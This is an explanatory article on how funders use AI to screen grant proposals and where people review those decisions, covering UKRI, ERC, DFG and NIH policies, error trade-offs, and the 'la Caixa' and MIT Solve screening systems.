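# Human Oversight of AI That Screens and Selects Proposals

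## How automated screening works and where people can review it

Human oversight of AI screening means people checking, correcting or replacing the decisions of software that sorts applications. In a typical case, scientists, charities or companies compete for research grants by sending proposals to a funder. Screening is the first sorting of those proposals, before any full review of their merit. Funders call it triage, a term from emergency medicine, when it sorts proposals into groups that get different treatment (pass, reject or refer to a person).

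Funders' staff have long sorted proposals by hand, using simple software to catch late forms and missing files. AI systems can now also estimate merit. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's research funding, funded a 2026 cybersecurity call in which AI removed half of the applications before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). How much people need to read depends a good deal on which stage of selection the software handles.

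### From submission to appeal

When a researcher applies to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, software on the submission website checks the files before the ERC receives them. It looks for missing parts, inconsistent data, viruses and files of the wrong type or size, and the researcher cannot submit until it has finished. Under the *ERC Rules of submission and evaluation under Horizon Europe* (2024), a proposal that exceeds the page limit can still be submitted, but the system may blank out the extra pages.

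Staff then check completeness and eligibility. *After submission*, a University of Leeds guide to the usual process, describes how office staff find missing attachments and wrong formats, while a programme manager checks that the topic fits the scheme and the applicant is eligible. At this point, the funder can return the proposal to the university or reject it outright. ERC staff may ask for missing information, provided the answer does not substantially change the proposal. If eligibility is unclear, they may convene a committee to advise the official who decides, and reviewers can continue reviewing the proposal in the meantime.

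The next step is a first sorting on merit. In some calls at NERC, the British research council for environmental science, panel members give each application a provisional score with comments, and the lowest-scoring ones go no further. The remaining applicants can respond to the comments before a second panel meets, according to NERC's *What happens after you submit your application*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sorts applications by deciding which ones its panels will discuss. Its panels used to discuss about half of all applications. After a lapse in government funding in 2025 left a backlog, NIH cut that to about a third and marked the middle third "competitive but not discussed". Those applications have written critiques from three reviewers but no panel score, and staff can still recommend them for funding, according to NIH's *My Application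 Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026). Human screening can therefore be quick and harsh too, although at NIH three people had read every proposal.

Expert review is the slow part. Specialists in the field each assess the proposal against published criteria, normally without comparing it to competing proposals. The ERC requires at least three reviewers, or two when a call is heavily oversubscribed. A panel then weighs the proposal, the reviews and the applicant's reply, and agrees a score. According to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, the funder sorts scored applications into three tiers where it can. It gives priority to the top tier, rejects the bottom one, and funds some of the middle tier with whatever money remains, sometimes choosing by lot.

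UKRI requires staff who took no part in the assessment to make the final funding decision. If our biologist is turned down, she can complain that UKRI broke its own procedures, but she cannot appeal the decision, according to UKRI's *Make a complaint*. NIH's *Appeals of Initial Scientific Review* likewise allows appeals over flawed procedure but not over funding decisions. By contrast, Ireland's health research funder, the HRB (2026), accepts appeals over eligibility, shortlisting and funding from applicants who think it treated them unfairly.

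### Is it eligible, is it complete, is it good?

A screen may answer any of these questions, and they call for different amounts of judgement.

Much of the completeness check is mechanical, but NIH's software can only tell whether a PDF is in the right slot of the form, not what it contains. Staff therefore check by hand that the critical sections are there, as NIH's *How We Check for Completeness* describes. Eligibility checks also combine automation and human judgement. A database lookup shows whether the applicant's organisation has a current registration, while a member of staff judges whether the topic fits NIH's mission. Deadlines can require judgement too, because NIH keeps submission open after the due date and considers late applications one by one, based on the reasons given in the cover letter.

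UKRI left 18,065 applications to Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, out of the statistics for 2015 to 2026 because they broke the competition's published rules and so never reached assessment. Some had start dates or costs outside the limits, which a program can check by arithmetic. Others gave one-word answers where the form asked for complex information, or had aims that did not match the competition's. Judging whether aims match takes interpretation, and an applicant might reasonably dispute the result.

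Merit is a matter of judgement, and experts disagree about it. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) obtained the scores for 2,267 applications to two British research councils, one for social science and one for engineering and physical science. They measured how similarly two reviewers ranked the same proposals, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.24 for reviewers and 0.38 for panel members, who score many proposals in a call and see the reviews first. There is therefore no set of correct scores against which to check a machine's assessment of merit. The best available standard is what a full human review would have decided, though a second set of reviewers might well have decided differently.

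### How a text becomes a score

The oldest screening systems use rules. A programmer writes a condition, such as a budget above £500,000, and the software labels any proposal that meets it ineligible. The same input always gets the same label, and the funder can tell an applicant exactly which condition made the proposal ineligible. Rules work on things that software can count or look up, so a nonsensical proposal could still pass a minimum word count.

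To train a classifier, engineers collect old proposals along with their outcomes and convert each text into a list of numbers, such as how often certain words occur. They then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted total separates past successes from past failures as well as possible. Logistic regression, the simplest common version, converts the total *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A new proposal with a total of 0 gets a 50% chance of success, and one with a total of −2 gets about 12%. The weights reproduce the earlier panels' habits, both good and bad.

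A prompted language model is a general-purpose text system, like those behind chatbots, that works without a file of past decisions. The user gives it instructions in ordinary prose. Thelwall and colleagues based their instructions on the criteria that UKRI publishes for applicants and reviewers, added two sections of the proposal, and asked for a score. Because such a model's output varies from run to run, they asked up to ten times with slightly different wording and averaged the scores. A proposal that scores 4 four times and 5 once averages 4.2, which may place it slightly above one that scores 4 every time.

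Even after averaging, the models' scores were not equivalent to reviewers' marks. In one engineering call, the human scores, on a scale of 1 to 6, had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 0.82. The best-performing model's scores had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of only 0.29. Rejecting every proposal below 4 would have removed a sizeable share of them on the human scores and almost none on the model's. Thelwall and colleagues therefore used the scores only to rank proposals. Agreement between that ranking and the ranking by reviewers' average scores was 0.26, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The study used small and medium-sized models that could run inside UKRI's secure computers, and these were much weaker than the strongest models now available.

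### Two kinds of error

However the score is produced, the funder must choose a threshold, the score at which a proposal is handled differently. In a hypothetical pool of 100 proposals, 20 of which a full review would keep, the funder might set the threshold so that the screen rejects 50.

| | Screen passes | Screen rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review would keep | 16 | 4 (wrongful rejections) | 20 |
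| Full review would turn down | 34 (wrongful passes) | 46 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A wrongful rejection, or false negative, removes a proposal that full review would have kept. A wrongful pass, or false positive, advances a proposal that full review then rejects. Recall is the share of worthy proposals that the screen keeps, here 16 out of 20, or 80%.

A system can look good or bad depending on which of these figures a funder quotes. Of the 50 rejections, 46 (92%) were right, but the other four were a fifth of the worthy proposals. Suppose the funder lowers the threshold so that the screen rejects only 30 proposals, one of them worthy. Recall rises from 80% to 95%, but 51 weak proposals now go on to reviewers, and the share of all 100 that the screen sorts correctly drops from 62% to 48%. The more cautious setting is worse by that last measure, but whether it is worse overall depends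 on how serious each kind of error is, and the two are seldom equally serious.

### Where people can come in

With the first threshold, the one that rejects 50 of the 100, a funder could put human readers in any of five places.

- People read every case. That means 100 readings, and in principle a reader could catch any of the errors. The screen then saves time only if its output makes each reading shorter.
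- People read the rejections only, which halves the work. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" works this way: language models pick out proposals unlikely to succeed, and people check them quickly to guard against mistakes, as Thelwall and colleagues report. Wrongful passes go unchecked at this point, but they meet expert reviewers later anyway.
- People read the doubtful cases only, perhaps the 20 proposals with scores nearest the threshold. A worthy proposal with a very low score gets no reader.
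- People read a random sample, without seeing what the system said. If they draw 10 of the 50 rejections, there is about a 40% chance that the sample contains none of the four wrongful ones. A sample of this kind estimates how often the system errs, and needs far larger numbers to do it well; it rescues hardly anybody. The ERC already has people who examine a process in place of its cases. It can hire independent observers to watch whether reviewers follow the procedure, and they give no view on any proposal.
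- People read appeals only. This costs least, and it relies on applicants to suspect a mistake and on the funder to hear them. UKRI's ordinary rules would not let an applicant appeal a rejection on merit at all. In the cybersecurity call people did come in, but only after a backlash, when the organisers agreed to look again at all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

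A funder can combine these methods. For instance, reading all the doubtful cases and a sample of the confident rejections would cover some proposals that either method alone would miss.

### Why funders want to automate

UKRI received 17,925 applications in the financial year 2019–20 and 24,172 in 2025–26, a rise of 35%, according to its *Statistical Publication*. Other funders have seen steeper growth. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that the Research on Research Institute compared 12 of them around the world and found on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

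The share of assessed UKRI applications that won an award fell from 27% in 2023–24 to 19% in 2025–26. The number of applications assessed also fell, from 28,177 to 19,082, so these figures do not support blaming the flood of applications for the lower success rate. Awards fell faster, from 7,606 to 3,567. UKRI attributes this largely to its budget, since it committed less money up front and paused some calls. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) also cites tighter finances, alongside AI-assisted writing, and adds that fewer opportunities put researchers under more pressure to win those that remain. An earlier release (UKRI, 2025) showed assessed applications doubling between 2017–18 and 2024–25, to 30,550. UKRI has since changed what it counts and now gives 27,669 for 2024–25, so the old and new series are not comparable.

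Whatever the cause, reviewers have a lot to read. With three reviewers each, 19,082 applications would need more than 57,000 reviews, about four in five of them for unfunded proposals. UKRI also wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031. Screening out even a quarter of the applications would spare reviewers some 14,000 reviews a year, but it is difficult to do this safely.

### Where the views part

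Some people hold that a person should judge every proposal. Others would let machines decide the clear cases and send the rest to people. A third group would have people test the system as a whole and let it make the individual decisions. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many worthy proposals a screen loses, and partly about whether losing one is worse than sending reviewers ten weak ones. Reading every proposal protects applicants only if the readers notice the machine's mistakes instead of going along with them. Referring uncertain cases works only if the system flags the cases it would get wrong, and if the reviewer has the time and authority to decide differently. Testing a sample of decisions works only if the funder can measure the error rate and would stop using a system that failed.

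Missing information complicates every form of screening. A proposal with a gap may be weak or may only be missing a page, and the funder has to choose between rejecting it, guessing what is missing, and asking the applicant. People also disagree about whether a funder owes applicants a human decision even where a machine would decide just as well, and error rates cannot settle that question.

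## The view that a person should judge every proposal

The European Research Council (ERC) has probably stated this view most clearly. In March 2026 its Scientific Council, the group of researchers who set its policy, issued guidelines for panel members and outside reviewers based on two principles. Reviewers must not delegate the evaluation of a proposal to an AI system, and they must keep the proposal confidential. Many funders require confidentiality, but the rule against delegation is stricter because it applies even when the software is perfectly secure. The ERC makes no exception for software that evaluates proposals well.

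### What reviewers may ask a machine to do

The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bars a reviewer from reading an AI summary in place of the proposal, even if the model runs on her own computer and no data leave it. She also may not ask a model to assess the proposal's methods or novelty, or to draft a review for her to rewrite. Even after reading the whole proposal and writing her own review, she may not ask a model whether she missed an important point, because the ERC considers deciding what is important to be part of the evaluation.

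A reviewer can still use AI for smaller jobs, such as polishing or translating her report or looking up the topic of a proposal, as long as she discloses none of the proposal's text. A secure tool may expand her bullet points into paragraphs if it adds no judgements, although the ERC prefers the bullet points. She may also upload a proposal to her university's own system if the contract rules out storage, training and unauthorised access, but she cannot ask that system to summarise or assess the proposal.

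These rules govern reviewers, so no reviewer would break them if the ERC used software to reject proposals before any reviewer saw them. Rejecting proposals this way would still be hard to reconcile with the principle, because no person would have judged the rejected proposals.

Germany's main research funder, the DFG, also reserves judgement for the reviewer but allows more help from AI. Its rules, in force since 16 April 2026, let reviewers enter a proposal into a model run on their own device, by a trustworthy institution such as a university, or by a company whose contract protects the data. The DFG's *Guideline on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Review Process* (2026) allows the model to find relevant literature or turn notes into full text, provided the notes already make the reviewer's opinion clear. Reviewers must disclose such uses and may not let a model generate substantial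 parts of a review without assessing the proposal independently. That seems to let a reviewer start from a machine-written passage and rework it, which the ERC rules out.

NIH is stricter than both. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, with possible exceptions for technology a reviewer needs for accessibility. NIH (2026) restated the ban in May. The Australian Research Council lets its assessors use AI to correct grammar, spelling and formatting and to make their drafts more readable, but not to help form an opinion of an application. The council may discard an assessment if it suspects misuse, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*.

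### Why the reading itself matters

People who hold this view consider reading a proposal part of judging it, because whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out. Suppose a chemist's whole project depends on an odd result from a failed experiment, which the proposal describes in one paragraph. If a model omits that paragraph from its summary, it has in effect decided the outcome. The reviewer would be assessing a different project from the one the chemist described, and she could not tell because she never saw the paragraph.

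Human panels delegate too. Members often score proposals after seeing other people's reviews, and few will have studied every proposal closely. But a panel member can ask a colleague why she dismissed an odd result, and the colleague has to defend her answer in front of other experts.

A further argument is that the reason for a rejection should come from somebody who can answer for it. The DFG holds that review requires subject expertise and ethical judgement, which AI systems by their nature lack, so a reviewer cannot transfer responsibility to an AI system. When the ERC (2026) announced its guidelines, it likewise stressed that reviewers remain fully responsible for assessing proposals and writing reviews. A language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any score, but it cannot stand by that reason or take the blame if it is wrong. This helps explain the ban on machine-written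 first drafts, since a reviewer who edits one may end up defending a verdict she did not reach herself.

It is less clear how much this protects applicants. UKRI and NIH do not hear appeals against judgements of merit, so reviewers answer to the panel and the funder, and hardly at all to the applicants they reject. This leaves aside whether the law entitles applicants to more. A person can also take responsibility for a judgement that software informed, as the DFG's rules assume. The argument does rule out rejections on merit that no person has made, such as those in the cybersecurity call.

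AI screening may also disadvantage unusual research. A classifier learns from past decisions and a language model learns from existing text, so a new idea may have little in common with the successful proposals either was trained on. The DFG warns that generative AI may favour established approaches over ones that could change a field, which it calls status quo bias. It presents this as a risk rather than a measured effect.

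People have the same tendency. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. She has no established dataset or agreed measure of success, and might spend the first year creating them. A rival who proposes to study a popular English-language system already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the rival's project more feasible, but if panels always reason like that, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. NIH has long worried about this in its own panels. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) lists among the agency's concerns that reviewers tend to avoid risk and may overlook innovative research.

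Software might even help identify unusual proposals. The UK Metascience Unit, a team from UKRI and the British government that studies how science works, has supported research into AI-based measures of novelty and wants to develop others for rigour and impact, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). The novelty argument is therefore stronger against a screen trained to imitate past awards than against AI in general, and a human reader won't necessarily select the unusual proposal either.

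### The argument from confidentiality

A proposal contains unpublished ideas that may have taken years to develop. A reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot hands those ideas to a company, which may store them or train a model on them. In Germany, doing this may be scientific misconduct, and the ERC warns of possible commercial liability. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* cautions that nobody can guarantee that what users enter into these tools will stay confidential.

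The confidentiality argument has the widest support among funders, but it gives the least support to the view that a person must judge every proposal. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023), from the US agency that funds most basic science outside medicine, bars reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools that the agency has not approved. No generative AI tool met the agency's standards at the time, and the objection would not apply to one that did. NIH's ban is broader, but in 2023 NIH also justified it by saying that nobody could be sure where the data would go.

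Confidentiality concerns also apply differently to reviewers and funders. In June 2026 UKRI, the medical charity Wellcome and other British funders revised the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* (2023). The revised statement repeats that reviewers must not put applications into generative AI tools, and adds material on the funders' own use of such tools. The two positions are consistent if the only concern is leaks, because a funder can control its own computers. Someone who believes that people should not delegate judgment to AI would object to both uses.

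### UKRI's middle course

UKRI wants to keep human judgement central while finding out what AI could do. In September 2026 it announced eight measures to begin in October, three of which change who sorts or reviews proposals.

UKRI will test an initial triage in which its own staff could reject some applications before expert review. Journals call this desk rejection when an editor turns down a paper without sending it to referees. A person still makes the decision, but that person may know much less about the subject than a reviewer. UKRI is working on the method with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland.

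It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which the applicants to a call review each other's proposals, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If 200 applicants each review five proposals, every proposal gets five reviews. UKRI describes earlier trials by its research councils as promising. However, applicants are judging their competitors, and busy ones may look for shortcuts. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* for one British scheme bars applicants from using generative AI to prepare reviews and from declaring conflicts of interest just to reduce their workload.

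UKRI and the Metascience Unit will test AI retrospectively by comparing what it would have concluded about past applications with the decisions that people made at the time. No applicant can lose a grant through this trial, whereas applicants to the cybersecurity call could. The trial could show, for example, that a proposed threshold would have rejected many applications that were funded. It cannot show that the original panels were right, because a model that closely matched their decisions might reproduce their caution about unfamiliar work.

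The other five measures deal mostly with the volume of applications and the design of calls. UKRI will limit the number of applications to some popular calls and concentrate its funding for government and societal priorities on larger, longer awards. Programme directors will get more freedom to choose how to assess proposals. UKRI will also use interviews or similar checks for higher-risk awards and try a scoring method that weighs excellence against the aims of the call.

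A strict believer in non-delegation could accept nearly all of this. They would disagree if the AI did well in the trial and UKRI then wanted to use it on new applications, because under the ERC's principle a good trial result would not be enough to justify that use.

### If human review is slow and inconsistent

Requiring a human judgement is worth less if that judgement comes late and depends heavily on who makes it. Research Agenda reports that Ben Steyn, co-head of the Metascience Unit, cites the subjectivity, pace and cost of peer review among the reasons to develop alternatives. Reviewers often rank the same proposals differently, and in the study by Thelwall and colleagues, agreement between the best model and individual reviewers was almost as high as agreement among the reviewers themselves.

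Human review takes a lot of work, as NIH's recent experience shows. When its staff returned in November 2025 after a 43-day government shutdown, more than 32,000 applications were waiting and NIH had cancelled 379 review meetings, according to Jacobson. Within two weeks the staff had rescheduled 567 meetings with 18,900 reviewers. The recovery depended on reviewers' willingness to help, but also on panels discussing fewer applications.

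NIH kept that second change, the limit on panel discussions, after the backlog it was meant to clear was gone (*Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, 2026). It did so because in September 2026 it had more than 35,000 applications under review for its next round and expected the total to go well past the previous record of 33,640. Applicants still get the written critiques, but if the panel discusses a proposal, the applicant no longer gets a narrative account of the discussion, only a sentence on how far the panel agreed and a list of the main points behind the score. When there are too many applications, human review can also give applicants less of the reasoning that its defenders value.

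Defenders of human review can reply that funders should improve it before they replace it. NIH reviewers used to score five criteria, and their overall scores depended mostly on the proposed methods. In 2025, NIH tried to improve its review by regrouping the criteria into three factors: the importance of the research, its rigour and feasibility, and whether the team has the expertise and resources it needs. The importance score now limits how good the overall score can be.

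Jacobson compares more than 10,000 applications from before the change with a similar number from the first round after it. The analysis estimates how many standard deviations the overall score moves when one criterion's score moves by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. Before the change, the figure was 0.65 for methods, 0.25 for significance and 0.09 for innovation. Afterwards it was 0.56 for rigour and feasibility and 0.46 for importance, which combines significance and innovation. Thousands of reviewers changed how they weighted the criteria within one round, although some of this shift follows directly from the new limit on overall scores, and the figures do not show whether NIH chose better research.

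The reform does little about disagreement between reviewers. Defenders of human review can point out that several people with different blind spots may correct one another, while a single model used on every application repeats its mistakes across the whole call. This is a good reason to avoid relying on one model, but a weaker reason to exclude AI altogether, since a funder could add a model to a group of human reviewers. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one of the reviewers, which the ERC's principle would forbid however well the model worked.

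The usual way to speed up review without automation is to receive fewer proposals. NIH considers at most six applications per principal investigator each year, a limit it attributes partly to AI tools increasing the number of applications. Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI* summarises a workshop that the association of research organisations held with the ERC in September 2026 for representatives of more than 40 organisations. Twenty organisations reported using or considering measures such as caps, limits on resubmission, early screening and less frequent calls. Some funders are also exploring lotteries and AI-assisted screening.

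Caps leave reviewers more time for each proposal, but they also keep some ideas from reaching the funder. NIH does not judge a researcher's seventh idea of the year, with or without AI. When a funder limits the number of applications per university, the university has to choose among its own researchers. Salmon cites a 2023 review commissioned by UKRI, which warned that this moves the burden to universities and could add bias, and that universities may have less experience of selection. A university can also turn down a worthy proposal without the funder ever knowing it existed.

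## The view that machines may settle clear cases and people the rest

Supporters of a division of labour would have software handle the cases whose outcome is hardly in doubt and people judge the others. They prefer this to limiting applications, which saves reviewers' time by keeping ideas out before anyone has read them.

The argument starts from how few applicants can win. Funders may receive 5, 25 or even more than 100 proposals for each award, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, money for five, and three reviewers per proposal. If software could reliably pick out the 30 weakest, the funder would avoid 90 reviews. It could reassign those reviews to the 30 proposals that did best with their first three reviewers, giving every serious contender six. Reviewers often disagree, so a fourth opinion on a close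 contender is more likely to change who gets the money than a third opinion on a proposal with no chance.

Reviewers are also hard to recruit. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a *Nature* report, quotes Ines Bouzón-Arnáiz of the "la Caixa" Foundation as saying that good ones refuse when the workload is big. Applications for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships have risen by 142%, according to Times Higher Education. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon expect AI agents, which can carry out a task in many steps, to add to the workload. Their *Nature* commentary, summarised in RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, warns that agents could bring down the present way of awarding grants.

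This approach works only if software can tell which cases are clear. "la Caixa" and MIT Solve, an American programme for social entrepreneurs, have both relied on software to do this with real applicants, but they ask people to check different decisions.

### How "la Caixa" screens biomedical proposals

The Foundation launched its CaixaResearch Health programme in 2017 to fund biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. A grant lasts three years and pays up to €500,000 to a single organisation or €1 million to a consortium. The programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year, and its latest success rate was 6.7%, according to *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024). After an eligibility check, about 200 outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and roughly 80 applicants go on to interviews.

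Three experts assess each proposal. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook on AI for research funders, reports that most proposals are very strong, but staff thought it wasteful to recruit three people to reject those that clearly were not. The staff wanted software to find proposals that the experts would probably score low.

The Foundation and its contractors trained three language models on the full text of earlier proposals and the scores experts had given them. They left out personal data and the section on the team's background. The models' developers had already trained them on biomedical writing. All three are classifiers, which assign each proposal to one of three classes. They do not generate text, although Science|Business called the system generative AI.

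The classes come from the experts' scores. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54, the top class covered scores above 6.19, and the middle class was the 0.65-point range between them. If a proposal's score is the average of three marks, a single expert who marks it two points lower reduces the average by 0.67, which is enough to move a proposal from just inside the top class to the bottom one. The models are therefore trained on labels that depend partly on which experts reviewed each proposal.

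The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. If two models put it at the bottom and one in the middle, it goes straight to the experts. This rule protects applicants from an error that only one model makes. It protects them less against errors that all three share, which may well exist because the models were trained on the same proposals and scores.

Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each flagged proposal. They know the models flagged it. They do not score it, and decide only whether there is reasonable doubt about leaving it out. If either has such a doubt, the proposal goes to full review. Foundation staff call this step "content eligibility" (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025, *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*). The name is a little misleading, because the models predict the score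 a proposal would get, which has more to do with merit than with eligibility in the usual sense.

Nobody separately checks the proposals that the models let through, because the experts will read them anyway. The Foundation also worries little about applicants gaming the models, since the experts would still reject a nonsensical proposal that got through.

Applicants learn about the screen in advance and can opt out of it, according to *Funding by Algorithm*. But in 2024, applicants the system rejected could not contest the decision. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who described the system that year, called this their major concern, partly because the two readers look at each proposal only superficially.

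### What the readers reinstated

In 2022 the Foundation secretly ran the screen alongside its normal process. All 546 eligible proposals went to the experts as usual, so staff could later see what happened to those the system would have rejected. The screen went live in 2023. The figures for the 2025 round come from *Nature*, via Briefly.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Reinstated by readers | Left out |
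|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |

In 2025 the experts received 638 proposals: 592 that the models never flagged and 46 that were flagged and then reinstated. The Foundation funded 34 of the 638, but these figures don't show how many of those 34 had been reinstated.

The 38% reinstatement rate is also not the models' error rate. Readers reinstate a proposal if they think it might deserve a full review, which is a much lower bar than deserving a grant, and one doubtful reader is enough. If the two readers' doubts were independent, each would need to doubt only 21% of the flagged proposals for 38% to be reinstated. The experts' later verdicts are a better test of the models. None of the 30 proposals reinstated in the trial reached an interview. One of the 35 reinstated in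 2023 did, but it did not win a grant. If those 65 had been typical of the programme, about ten would have reached interviews. By the experts' standards, the models were mostly right about the reinstated proposals.

The 38% shows that the readers were not simply approving whatever the models proposed, but it is harder to tell whether they saved the right proposals. In the trial, one of the 86 proposals that both the models and the readers turned down went on to win funding. The readers also received 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and knew the pile contained some. They rejected one of these, and it too won funding. Both projects were very unlike the ones that usually succeed. The experts had mixed opinions of the flagged one because some thought its impact would be too local.

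Carbonell Cortés and colleagues take these results to show how important the readers are in rescuing wrongly flagged proposals. But the grant outcomes suggest otherwise, since the readers' 65 reinstatements in 2022 and 2023 led to no grants, and in the trial they missed the one flagged proposal that did earn one. There is not yet any evidence that the readers improve the choice of winners. They may still be worth keeping, because they could catch a serious mistake in another year and because they ensure that a person has at least looked at everything the Foundation rejects.

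Losing one winner may be tolerable, since it would be 3% or 4% of the 25 to 33 grants the programme makes each year. But with only one such case, the true share of fundable proposals among those left out could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 6%. The live rounds cannot narrow that range, because experts never score the proposals that the Foundation leaves out.

The missing scores also affect training. Staff retrain the models every year on the latest call, and they plan to count proposals the screen removed as examples of the bottom group, even though no expert has scored them. If the readers wrongly confirm the rejection of an unusual project, the next year's models may learn that similar projects are weak.

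The share of reinstated proposals has risen since the trial, but the cause is unclear. The models may have become less accurate, or the readers may have become more cautious after hearing about the funded project they had turned down. Applicants' use of AI could also have changed how weak proposals read. To distinguish between these explanations, the Foundation would need experts to score some flagged proposals regardless of what the readers thought of them.

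### The evaluators' doubts

After the trial, the Foundation showed the readers the full results at a workshop, and many of them had objections.

The readers asked what criteria the models used. Staff said there were none, since the models only pick up statistical similarities between new proposals and old ones. Staff also acknowledged that a very innovative proposal might be flagged for being different, and said the readers were responsible for recognising its value. The readers asked for guidelines that stressed this responsibility. Recognising such value is a lot to ask of a quick reading, given that the two funded projects the readers turned down were both unusual.

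The readers also doubted that they could be neutral about a proposal once they knew an algorithm had discarded it, and they discussed whether the Foundation should withhold that information. The Foundation accepted that people feel pressure to agree with a machine, because agreeing spares them from justifying themselves. But it argued that readers here should lean towards disagreeing, because sending a weak proposal to the experts wastes a little time, while confirming a wrong rejection could lose a valuable project. It added that readers who did not know which proposals the models had flagged would have to assess all of them fully, which would save no work.

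That last reply is less convincing. In the trial, the readers knew that their pile contained some unflagged proposals and still judged by reasonable doubt. But only 13 of the 229 proposals in the pile were unflagged, so a reader could safely assume that at least one model had marked down any given proposal. A larger share of unflagged proposals would make that assumption less safe. The Foundation would have to add short readings to do this, rather than full reviews.

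Another worry was that the models would learn the prejudices of a small group of experts who score proposals year after year. The models are not given applicants' names, but they could still penalise a group if past experts had done so, for instance by marking down the English of non-native speakers. Before the trial, the Foundation had checked its past evaluations for bias, including by gender and geography, and found no evidence of it. It is also trying to enlarge the pool of experts and rotate them more often, which should reduce the influence of any one expert but would not remove a bias that most experts share.

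Many of the readers questioned whether the exercise was worth the trouble. In 2025 it took 244 short readings and spared the experts 228 reviews, three for each of the 76 proposals left out. This reduced the experts' work by about 11%, or roughly one review per expert. Some suggested holding a lottery among the proposals that pass the screen, which would take less work and arguably be fairer. The Foundation replied that such a lottery would fund some poor projects, because about 30% of the proposals reaching the experts are still immature. It also ruled out a lottery after expert review, because interviews change the order a great deal. In the 2020 round, a project's rank within its field moved by an average of nearly four places out of twelve between the experts' scores and the interview panel.

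On cost, the Foundation answered that any cut in the experts' workload helps, and that the system could save far more in larger programmes or at other funders. But the system may not transfer easily. When staff considered the same approach for the Foundation's own innovation programme, they found too few past proposals, and the proposals' format and the judging criteria varied too much. Such a system needs years of similar proposals that experts have judged in much the same way, and many funders change their calls too often to build up that record.

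### How MIT Solve screens applications

MIT Solve runs open competitions for people with technology-based ideas for social problems. It has received 28,200 applications and selected 460 winners since 2016, according to its *Funder Hub*. Its annual Global Challenges drew more than 2,900 applications in 2025. Reading them all for the first round would have taken staff over 190 hours, according to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*. That is only about four minutes per application, so the alternative to the software was a quick read by staff, not expert review.

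MIT Solve built its tool with researchers at Harvard Business School and the University of Washington. For each application, the tool estimates a "passing probability", the likelihood that it will reach the next round under MIT Solve's screening criteria. The tool labels applications with high probabilities Pass, and they move on to expert reviewers. It labels those with low probabilities Fail, and they go no further. It labels the rest To Review, and a staff member decides each of them.

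The tool halved the time staff spent on screening. Wagh and Hanna report in *The Future of Grant-Making* that, in an earlier experiment, AI advice had not made MIT Solve's evaluators much faster at each application. The saving therefore probably comes from applications that no staff member reads at this stage. If staff took as long as before on each application they did read, they still read about half of the applications.

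MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports a later staff review of the doubtful applications, labeled To Review. The share that people rejected ranged from 59% in the economic prosperity challenge to 73% in health. The applications that people advanced had a higher average passing probability than those they rejected, so the tool's estimates were somewhat informative even in the middle of the range. Only 3% of To Review applications reached the semifinals.

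MIT Solve concludes that it could adjust its cutoffs and leave people less to read. That may be right, but the 3% semifinalist rate among doubtful applications is not enough to show it. Few applications of any kind become semifinalists, and at that rate a thousand doubtful ones would still produce about 30. To know what it would lose, MIT Solve would have to compare the 3% with the rate among applications marked Pass, and check how many of the doubtful applications that became semifinalists had probabilities just above the cutoff for Fail.

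Staff also checked 80 of the applications that the tool had decided by itself, and agreed with it on 70. Of the other ten, it had passed eight that staff would have failed, which the expert reviewers could still correct, and failed two that staff would have passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one of those two and wrong about the other, although they thought the wrongly failed application would not have reached the semifinals.

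One clear mistake in 80 is encouraging, but the share of Fail decisions that were wrong matters more to applicants. Staff initially disputed two Fail decisions, which is 5% of them if 40 of the 80 were failures and 20% if only ten were.

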